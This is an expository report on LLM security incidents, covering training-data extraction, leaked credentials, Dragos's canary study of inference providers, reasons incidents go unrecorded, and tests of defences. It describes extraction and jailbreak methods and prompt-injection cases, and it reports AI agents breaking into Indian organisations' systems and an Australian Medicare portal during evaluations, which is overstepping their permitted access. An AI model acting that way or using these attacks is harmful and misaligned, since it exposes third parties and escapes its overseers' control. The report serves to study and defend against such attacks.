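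Luda replied with sentences stored in a database. ChatGPT has no such database, but a model can memorise passages during training and later reproduce them, as researchers had shown with earlier models. Developers hoped that the extra training that turns a model into an assistant would prevent this, because an assistant answers questions rather than simply continuing a text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word, often hundreds of times, then produced other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. One possible explanation is that a long repetition affects the model much like the marker between documents in training, after which a model starts a new text.

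OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers searched for ChatGPT's output in about ten terabytes of text collected from the public web. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched, since a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. For about $200 in fees, they recovered over 10,000 different passages. They estimated that a larger budget would yield around a gigabyte of memorised text.

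The passages included a real person's email signature with contact details, and 16.9% of the outputs the researchers tested contained memorised personal information. But they could confirm that a passage was memorised only if it also appeared in their own text collection, so they probably missed some, and everything they confirmed was already on the public web. The study did not show that anyone could retrieve what a particular customer had typed into ChatGPT.

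The researchers told OpenAI about the problem at the end of August 2023 and published three months later. OpenAI then blocked requests for endless repetition, which stopped one way of extracting the memorised text but did not remove it from the model.

Later models memorise text too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. A famous novel is easy to extract because models memorise text better the more often it appears in their training data, and the web has many copies and quotations of it. A meeting transcript that a Samsung employee pasted once would be much harder to recover, even if OpenAI had trained on it.

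### Live passwords in training data

Some confidential text occurs many times in training data. In February 2025, Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, reported finding about 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use for training. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that 63% of them appeared on more than one page and that one key appeared 57,029 times.

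The company later searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which he estimates covered 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people.

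An attacker doesn't need to extract these credentials from a model, because the datasets are public and anyone can search them, as Truffle Security did. The scans show that developers who train on public data can't assume it contains no secrets, though they don't show how many of the credentials a model has memorised or how many a thief has used. Filtering credentials out of the data before training would help, but only their owners can cancel them.

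### Two million prompts with bait

Nasr and colleagues could recognise leaked text because they had copies of it. Nobody outside a company has copies of its private prompts, so a researcher who wants to know where prompts go has to make up secrets and put them in prompts. Dragos, a US cybersecurity company, did this in a 2026 study led by its chief research officer, HD Moore.

From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a unique set of fake login details, including a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. The team then waited for someone to open an address or use a key. Any use of this bait, known as a canary, would identify the prompt it came from and the service that had received it.

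The service matters because a prompt may pass through several companies. Many programmers buy access through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one connection and forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. That provider may forward it again. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), anoni.net's Chinese-language summary of the case, explains that each company handling the request can see the full prompt and response. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, Dragos mapped about 2,000 such routes, and hundreds included a system it could not identify.

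Dragos published its results on 19 November. At least three providers showed signs of a break-in, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, someone copied everything the team sent to one provider during several short periods, including about 200 Amazon keys. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that intruders tested some of the keys within hours, then used them for tens of thousands of requests. The keys were only about one in 10,000 of the prompts in the study, but the intruder took every test prompt sent in those periods, and Dragos concludes that the intruder almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too.

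In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen prompts had been sent with a request for zero data retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The providers may still have honored those requests, because an intruder inside the system can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it.

A second group of cases involved a marketplace where resellers compete to handle requests at the lowest price. A reseller could read and keep customers' prompts without breaking in, by switching on ordinary logging. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the login details from the prompts on the team's test servers. Dragos did not name the marketplace.

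### MiniMax's explanation

The third group concerned providers that appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings. In the main case, a Chinese AI developer's system extracted web addresses from over half of the prompts that the team sent to its model, and from about two thirds of those marked as private. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Dragos at first withheld the developer's name, but Moore later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax.

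According to Moore, someone or something using an internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the addresses two to three days after the team sent them. This happened only when prompts went to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models. On 24 November, MiniMax said its security system had stored web addresses from forwarded prompts and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. The company said it had since stopped this and deleted the addresses, and had found no evidence in the prompts it examined that conversations had reached third parties.

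That explanation fits the visits from Singapore, but not everything else Moore reported. One address turned up weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. We can't tell from the visits alone whether an employee was passing around customers' secrets or a security analyst was asking colleagues about a suspicious link.

Somebody also tried to download private collections of code mentioned in the prompts. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* says it is unclear who made these attempts or whether they obtained any code, and that MiniMax's statement addressed neither the attempts nor the Feishu link. Moore's team also detected unusual activity from the Moscow region, but could not establish that anyone in Russia had opened the addresses.

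Atlas Cloud, a US company that resold access to MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China. It stopped forwarding prompts to MiniMax and warned users of three of the models to treat any secrets they had submitted as exposed.

OpenRouter, an aggregator, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each a provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found had been broken into.

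### Why such leaks need a planted marker

Copying a prompt leaves the original where it was, so the customer notices nothing. Even if a thief uses a stolen secret, the customer can rarely tell how the thief got it. Suppose a small firm puts a real cloud key in a prompt, and a month later a stranger runs up a bill with it. The key is also in the firm's code, on two laptops and in an old email to a contractor. Any of these could be the source, and the firm would probably suspect the contractor before the company that ran the model. A canary key exists in only one prompt, which rules out these other sources.

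Most confidential text doesn't contain a key. A competitor who reads a sales plan can act on it without opening a link or logging in. If someone had copied Samsung's meeting transcript from a server in 2023, Samsung would have had no way to find out. Dragos's study has the same limit, since a canary doesn't reveal a reader who never uses it. The study therefore gives a minimum for the services it tested, not an estimate for the whole industry. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

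A visit to a bait address shows that some system has processed the prompt, but that system may be a security scanner, as MiniMax says it was in its case. The use of a bait key is harder to explain innocently, especially when whoever uses it searches the account's storage and tries to gain more access, as the intruders did in the worst break-in.

Privacy settings help less than customers might expect because, in Moore's words, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts, but excluding those that store prompts takes a separate setting. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the intermediaries, though Dragos recorded repeat visits to its addresses even at some large US providers. Running a model on one's own computers avoids outside providers, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list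 costs $6,950.

OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to keep testing its providers. Customers can plant a fake key among their own files and treat any use of it as a sign of intrusion. But a thief who suspects bait may not use the key, so an unused key is only weak evidence that nobody has read the prompt.

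## How incidents drop out of the public record

Ordinary customers don't plant fake keys in their prompts, so a stranger can copy those prompts without anyone finding out. Even when somebody notices an incident, it can go unrecorded. The victim may blame something other than the model, or the operator may keep quiet. Sometimes no database covers that kind of case, or no journalist thinks it worth a story.

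### Five filters

An incident has to pass five filters before the public can both read about it and look it up. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to the LLM, and disclose it. A public register then has to list it, and the press has to cover it. If N incidents really happen, the number R that pass all five filters is:

R = N × d × a × s × r × p

Each lowercase letter is the share of cases that pass one filter: d for detection, a for attribution, s for disclosure, r for the register and p for the press. Nobody has measured these rates for LLM products, so the rates in the table are invented.

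| Filter | Invented pass rate | Cases left out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution to the LLM | 0.5 | 150 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 30 |
| Entry in a register | 0.5 | 15 |
| Press coverage | 0.3 | 4.5 |

None of these rates is extreme, yet fewer than one case in 200 reaches the public record. Doubling any one rate would double that share. Disclosure has the most room to improve because its rate is the lowest. If operators disclosed everything, 22.5 cases would reach the record, compared with 15 if they detected everything.

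That calculation changes one rate and leaves the others alone, but in practice the rates probably affect each other. Suppose better monitoring doubles detection to 0.6. The same logs would help investigators see what the model did, so attribution might rise to 0.8, and 14.4 cases would become public instead of 9. But if operators would rather not discuss most of the newly detected incidents, disclosure might fall to 0.1, which would reduce the total to 7.2. Similarly, a strict disclosure law might raise disclosure to 1 but lead companies to look less hard for incidents. If detection fell to 0.1 as a result, 7.5 cases would become public instead of 22.5.

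Detection is probably the most important step, because no later step can recover an incident that nobody noticed. The evidence people collect at the start also affects whether they can attribute the incident and whether they have anything to disclose.

Which incidents get through also depends on whether passing one filter makes an incident more likely to pass the others. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 incidents happen in front of users who post screenshots, and that these ten automatically pass the first three filters. If the press covers 90% of them and a register lists half of those, 4.5 get through, the same number as in the table. The other 990 could leave no trace. A handful of known cases might therefore be a small sample of all incidents, or it might include nearly all of the conspicuous ones and none of the quiet ones.

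### Detection

On 15 October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies' models and agents had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and evaluation. None of those organisations had noticed. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal data, using credentials they found in places such as public code and configuration files. CERT-In knew only because the AI companies had volunteered the information.

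A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, an agent working with data from an American company reached the systems of an IT firm in Noida that worked for that company. In another, agents found an organisation's passwords stored in plain text. The official described the damage as relatively limited because the developers had found the activity and warned the government in time. There is no public account of how long the developers took to do so.

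The developers also found these events late, by searching old records. According to the Indian defence think tank CAPSS (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. If each incident happened within a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them.

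These were ordinary breaches for the organisations whose systems the agents entered, but they were not strictly incidents in LLM products, because no customer was using the agents. They show that a victim can entirely miss an intrusion by an AI agent, but they don't give a detection rate. CERT-In was describing cases it had learned about from the developers. An Indian company that caught an agent itself might have blocked the connection and told nobody, or reported it as an ordinary intrusion.

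### Attribution to the model

An organisation that does notice a break-in may not connect it to a model. CERT-In described the weaknesses in the Indian cases as traditional failings, such as keys left in source code and disused interfaces still reachable from the internet. An administrator who read the logs would probably have seen a valid key in use and assumed a person had stolen it. Flaws in generated code are similarly hard to trace to an assistant.

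Planted instructions can be even harder to trace, because the text that misled the model may exist only while the model is working. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a tamper-proof copy of everything an agent reads. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specifically require entries for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory, or tasks that one agent hands to another.

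A web page might plant a false "preference" in an assistant's memory in January that the assistant acts on in August. By then, the operator may have deleted the record of the January visit. The August log would show only that the assistant followed a preference stored for its user. Even a complete log can be hard to interpret, because it may record where on a page an agent clicked but not that the click approved a payment.

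The formula does not account for mistakes that add false incidents to the public record. This happened with Google Bard, when an article described a researcher's demonstration, which had no victim, as a real attack.

### Disclosure

In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it broke into a web portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

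OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public reporting page. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The public learned of the break-in two weeks after that.

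The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticising OpenAI's delay and promising to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

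According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it found the activity while reviewing older runs after the Hugging Face incident in July, and wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, so another attacker could have used it during the weeks when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not.

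OpenAI explained the 2023 ChatGPT cache bug much sooner, but it could hardly have kept that incident quiet, because users had seen it on their own screens, whereas nobody in Australia had seen anything.

Many operators can also repair a product without telling anyone, because it runs on their own servers and a fix there reaches every user at once. The maker of a downloadable program has to ask users to install an update, and that request is public evidence that something was wrong. The first report of AI Dungeon's exposed stories would probably have stayed private if the flaw had not come back.

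### Where outsiders can report a flaw

Outsiders find many flaws before the operator does, and they need a way to report them. Piao, Woods and Li examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI, and their policies differed a lot by type of flaw.

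| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly welcome reports of flaws that threaten other customers or the vendor's own property. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI argues that problems in a model don't suit a bug bounty because engineers can't fix them directly. Eight vendors exclude problems without a demonstrable impact.

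These limits on what a company pays for are sensible, but they leave less of a record of near misses and of weaknesses the company can't fix. Some vendors offer a separate, unpaid channel for reporting them.

The study probably understates how many reports vendors accept. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI flaw that leaks data. The policy of Cursor, a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws, but the company fixed one that let a prompt injection run code and published an advisory. Researchers can still publish a flaw themselves when a vendor has no channel for reporting it, but they take a legal risk. Of the policies that don't mention AI, only 18% offer researchers any protection from legal action, compared with 67% of those that do.

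### Registers with no place for the case

Software flaws usually enter the public record with a CVE, which lets administrators check whether the version they run has a known flaw. Customers of a hosted LLM product have no version to check, so a vendor that has already fixed its server has little practical reason to request a CVE. Some vendors do so anyway. Pustozerova and colleagues give four examples of CVEs for flaws in AI agents, including EchoLeak, and all four are for products from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. These examples aren't a full count, but they suggest that whether a flaw gets a CVE depends partly on the vendor's usual practice.

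Prompt injection also fits poorly into the CVE system, which is built around faulty versions of programs. A model's tendency to follow planted text doesn't start in one version and end in the next. It is easier to assign a CVE to the software around the model, such as a filter that fails to remove a link. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues found so few catalogued vulnerabilities in which the attack had to pass through a model.

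Even when a flaw is in a register, people may not be able to find it by searching for LLMs. To collect their 295 GitHub advisories, Shifat and colleagues had to search for words such as "gpt" and "llama", and 35 of the results concerned software that had little or nothing to do with LLMs.

Of the 100 advisories read closely, 18 involved prompt injection. At that rate, about 47 of the 260 relevant advisories would involve it. One advisory in the collection describes a flaw in the language-processing package spacy-llm that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. The flaw is correctly categorized as code injection, but a reader browsing by category would not learn that the attack came through a prompt.

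The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm from AI, depends heavily on media reports and public submissions. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of its incidents through the end of 2024 to vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, and misinformation made up 15%. Security flaws and attacks made up less than 29%, since that figure also includes cases in which a system lacked capability or robustness.

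Piao and colleagues point out that misinformation is easy to notice because its authors want attention, whereas a company may quietly fix a technical flaw or never detect the attacker. The fourth and fifth filters overlap because the database relies on the press. An incident that no newspaper covers is unlikely to enter the database unless someone submits it.

Government records can be too vague for researchers to count the incidents they describe. CERT-In's warning has an official number, CIAD-2026-0049, and India's securities regulator, SEBI, lists it on its *Cyber Suraksha* website. But CERT-In did not publicly name the victims or the AI companies, so researchers can't match its cases with other accounts and risk counting the same incident twice or missing it.

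### What makes the news

DPD's swearing chatbot made headlines, though it did the company little harm. LLMSmith showed that attackers could take over the servers of live apps, but these more serious flaws had no effects visible to the public, and the work attracted little attention outside the security field.

A news story about a rude chatbot needs little more than a screenshot, because readers know the company and can see what happened without any background. The same was true of the Chevrolet dealer's one-dollar car. But a journalist covering the danger of running a model's code on a server first has to explain what a server does with code, and then that the people who got in did no damage.

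The journalists' choice is also defensible. DPD's chatbot had sworn at a customer, whereas the researchers had only shown what an attacker could do. Newspapers mainly report events, so they are less likely to cover a flaw that nobody has exploited. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to how serious the underlying weaknesses were.

The Medicare case received wide coverage even though OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any patient's records. Cyprus Mail listed it alongside earlier Australian data breaches, including those affecting 9.5 million customers at the phone company Optus and about 12.9 million people at the prescription service MediSecure. But the Medicare break-in was possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and the prime minister discussed it with reporters in New York. Later cases may get less attention, so a count based on press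 reports could fall while the number of incidents rises.

### What the law requires

A legal duty to report incidents could make the public record depend less on luck and novelty, but most of the new AI laws set reporting thresholds that the early incidents would not have reached.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms the Act lists, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*.

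OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, lists these harms as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The summary also covers events that "may cause" such harm, which would include near misses, but the Act's own wording is narrower.

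AI CERTs, a certification company, gives the reporting deadlines as two days for a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Companies have complained that the definition of a serious incident is hard to apply, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers few systems so far. A week earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission had not published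 its final guidance on Article 73 when the Forum wrote the timeline.

The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office supervises the system and will receive the reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Pustozerova and colleagues call it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject. Serious cybersecurity breaches can qualify, so the commitment might cover an agent breaking into a European government's server. But it applies only to providers of the most capable models, so it would not cover a small company that rents a model to run a game or a maths app.

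Two American states also concentrate on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The $30,000 bill from one case of LLMjacking is far below the damage threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

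Most of the early incidents would therefore go unreported under these laws even if every provision were in force. MathGPT, a maths app, exposed a secret key, but nobody suffered any of the listed harms. EchoLeak had no known victim. Thousands of custom GPTs reveal their instructions, and each disclosure might count as a small breach of confidentiality, but none would come close to qualifying as a serious incident.

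Data protection law has a lower threshold for reporting, and OpenAI did report the cache bug to the Irish authority. But that law covers only personal data, so it doesn't require companies to report stolen source code or a leaked system prompt. A notice to a regulator also doesn't automatically become public.

### The case against wider reporting

Lower thresholds would bring in more cases, but would also cost money and take attention. To reconstruct what an agent did, an operator may need to keep the agent's messages, tool calls, memory and everything it read. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this takes storage and computing power and can conflict with the duty to keep as little personal data as possible. They also worry that paperwork could cause failures, presumably by taking time from people who should be fixing the problem.

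Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If companies had to report every time a model followed a planted instruction, regulators might receive mostly trivial incidents, such as an agent printing random numbers because of text on a website. They would have to hire skilled staff to separate these from serious ones, such as an attempt to steal someone's email.

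Reports can also help attackers. A published method of prompt injection could keep working on other products for years, whereas a detailed account of a software flaw becomes less useful once users have installed the fix. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe the danger that an attacker might break into a company just so that the mandatory report will reveal its confidential information. Someone could also submit false reports and compare them with published totals to work out what happened to a competitor.

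Companies may report fewer incidents if they fear what the reports will expose. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about trade secrets contributed to under-reporting. They contrast it with aviation, where EU rules require people to report certain safety events, require identifying details to be removed, and protect those who report from punishment. For AI incidents, they suggest replacing free-form descriptions with broad categories so that published reports would reveal less. But a category such as "prompt injection, data exposed" might be too broad to help another operator find the same weakness.

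These objections are much stronger against publishing every incident in detail than against telling the victim promptly. A short private message to Services Australia in August would have had little downside for OpenAI, wouldn't have helped an attacker, and would have let the agency start repairing its server about four weeks earlier.

Security specialists seem to want more of this private sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from AI companies, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, though their disclosure statement doesn't single out incident sharing.

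The experts had in mind a trusted system connecting AI laboratories, other companies and governments. It could warn operators about an attack before it reached them. But it could also leave the public record almost as thin as it is now, because participants would have even less reason to publish what they had already shared in private.

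## Why the damage stayed limited

Thefts and small losses can go unrecorded, but a major disruption hardly could. Researchers and companies have offered four reasons why none happened: early products could do little, attackers had easier methods, people checked what the models produced, and defences improved. All four can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what will happen as products get permission to use more data and tools.

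### Products with little power

In a statement included in the December 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, Alex Komoroske, who often speaks about these risks, said there had been no massive attack because of "how early the adoption is, not because it's secured". The guest, Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking AI systems, agreed and knew of no very damaging event so far. In his view, a chatbot can do very limited damage unless it helps someone invent a new bioweapon, but an agent with badly chosen permissions can leak users' data or cost a company money.

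The podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, said in his introduction that AI tools had not yet been given enough power and were not yet widely adopted. The point about adoption is true only in a narrow sense. ChatGPT already had a huge audience in 2023, but products that could do serious damage on their own were still rare.

If this explanation is right, the largest losses should come from products with permission to move money, change records or search a whole company's files, even if attacks on them succeed no more often than before. Rachitsky gave an example from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to run internal services. A researcher got a harmless-looking ServiceNow agent to recruit more powerful agents, which could change database records and email the contents to outsiders. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on. Schulhoff wondered whether this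 was the first case with actual damage, but the account describes a researcher's test and mentions no victim.

Some specialists had expected a quiet year for the same reason. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked roughly two dozen researchers, mostly at a machine-learning conference, what the worst outcome of prompt injection would be that year. Malicious code and stolen data were the most common answers, but five people thought prompt injection wouldn't be that bad. One of them, Yiming Zhang, expected that people would not give agents broad enough access for an attack to do much harm, and guessed that damage would total less than $10 million by the end of 2025. There is no reliable total to check his guess against.

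Limited permissions can't fully explain why there was so little damage, because some products had broad ones. Microsoft 365 Copilot had broad access well before EchoLeak, yet Microsoft knew of no customer data stolen through that flaw. Attackers either didn't try to exploit it or didn't succeed.

### Easier ways to steal

A thief who wants a company's email can plant instructions and hope that an AI assistant follows them, or can phish an employee with a fake login page. Phishing works whether or not the employee uses an assistant.

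*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers rely on simple tactics. Many academic attacks craft their inputs using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning. One reaction to the idea of attacking machine learning systems was "Why do so?"

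In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. They found that many came from ignoring ordinary good practice in security and privacy. They also warned that published accounts leave out too much about the company and the product to study the attackers' motives properly, so the database is more useful for studying how attackers got in than why they chose that method.

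In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues wrote that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. This is the judgement of a large group of experts, but they offer no new evidence for it. They cite the two earlier studies, both from before agents became common.

The argument also fits some attacks better than others. Prompt injection needs no gradients, and job applicants do it with a simple line of white text. But it is unattractive to a thief because so much has to go right. The victim must use a vulnerable product and ask it something that brings in the planted text, and the product must have a way to send the data out. Javier Rando, another of the researchers in Jagielski's poll, called prompt injection attacks slow, with "a sparse success signal". An attacker who hears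 nothing back can't tell whether the victim had no assistant, never asked the right question, or had a product that resisted.

The known losses fit this explanation well. The $30,000 bill for stolen model access, for example, came from misused credentials and didn't involve tricking a model. But the damage may not stay limited, because attackers will switch to injection when it pays better than phishing. That could happen if someone automates injection, if companies get better at stopping phishing, or if the products come to hold more worth stealing.

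### A person before the action

With most early products, a person had to act before the model's output could have consequences. The car dealer's chatbot "agreed" to sell a car for one dollar, but the dealer kept the car. A coding assistant's suggestion had no effect until a programmer ran it. The remoteli.io bot was an exception because it posted its own replies, and it became one of the first public embarrassments.

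Developers of agents have tried to keep users involved in consequential actions. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, an agent can click and type on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and OpenAI asks users to check these requests carefully. Fortune (2025) also describes a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites.

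The protection a confirmation request gives depends on whether anyone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced on screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

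Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a program called a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so keeping the human check as well would have added very little. The remaining 110 commands would have got past both.

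The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer with real work to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the company's usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay much more attention to a single decision that matters than to each command in a long series.

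Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these sessions had already been flagged as suspicious, both rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

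None of this shows that people were a poor safeguard in 2022, because reading a chatbot's answer and deciding what to do with it is different from clicking through permission requests. A programmer using Alibaba Cloud's tool noticed a strange request for his details and sent nothing. If human checks did limit the damage, losses should rise as people approve more actions per hour or let them run without approval.

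### Better defences

The fourth and most hopeful explanation is that defenses improved. According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said in the summer of 2026, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic then published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm. The firm wrote 72 scenarios in which planted instructions told a coding agent to do irreversible harm, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

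Most of that resistance came from the models. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed actions automatically, and 19.03% succeeded when the model had full access and no review. OpenAI released a new version of its review feature shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may have been out of date.

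A public test had a similar outcome. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an assistant called Fiu on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and invited strangers to email it and try to make it reveal a secret file. Fiu had about 15 lines of instructions for protection. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Some senders posed as administrators or auditors, and one tried 20 variations in four minutes. Willison (2026) put the total at 6,000 attempts by June, and nobody had obtained the secret.

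To find attacks before outsiders do, OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes a planted instruction, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the instruction. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, an email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. OpenAI's announcement includes no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped.

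### How far the tests can be trusted

Zero successes in a fixed set of attempts don't rule out a small success rate, and a real attack might be harder to stop than those in either test. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and, unlike a criminal, did not adapt them to the models it was testing. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it to support a product decision, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat it, as Willison does. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing the code, and the second package steals whatever data it finds.

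Auto mode did worse in other tests. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not a rate for normal use either. In late August 2026, Willison reported that an independent researcher had found a way past auto mode that did not rely on a classic prompt injection.

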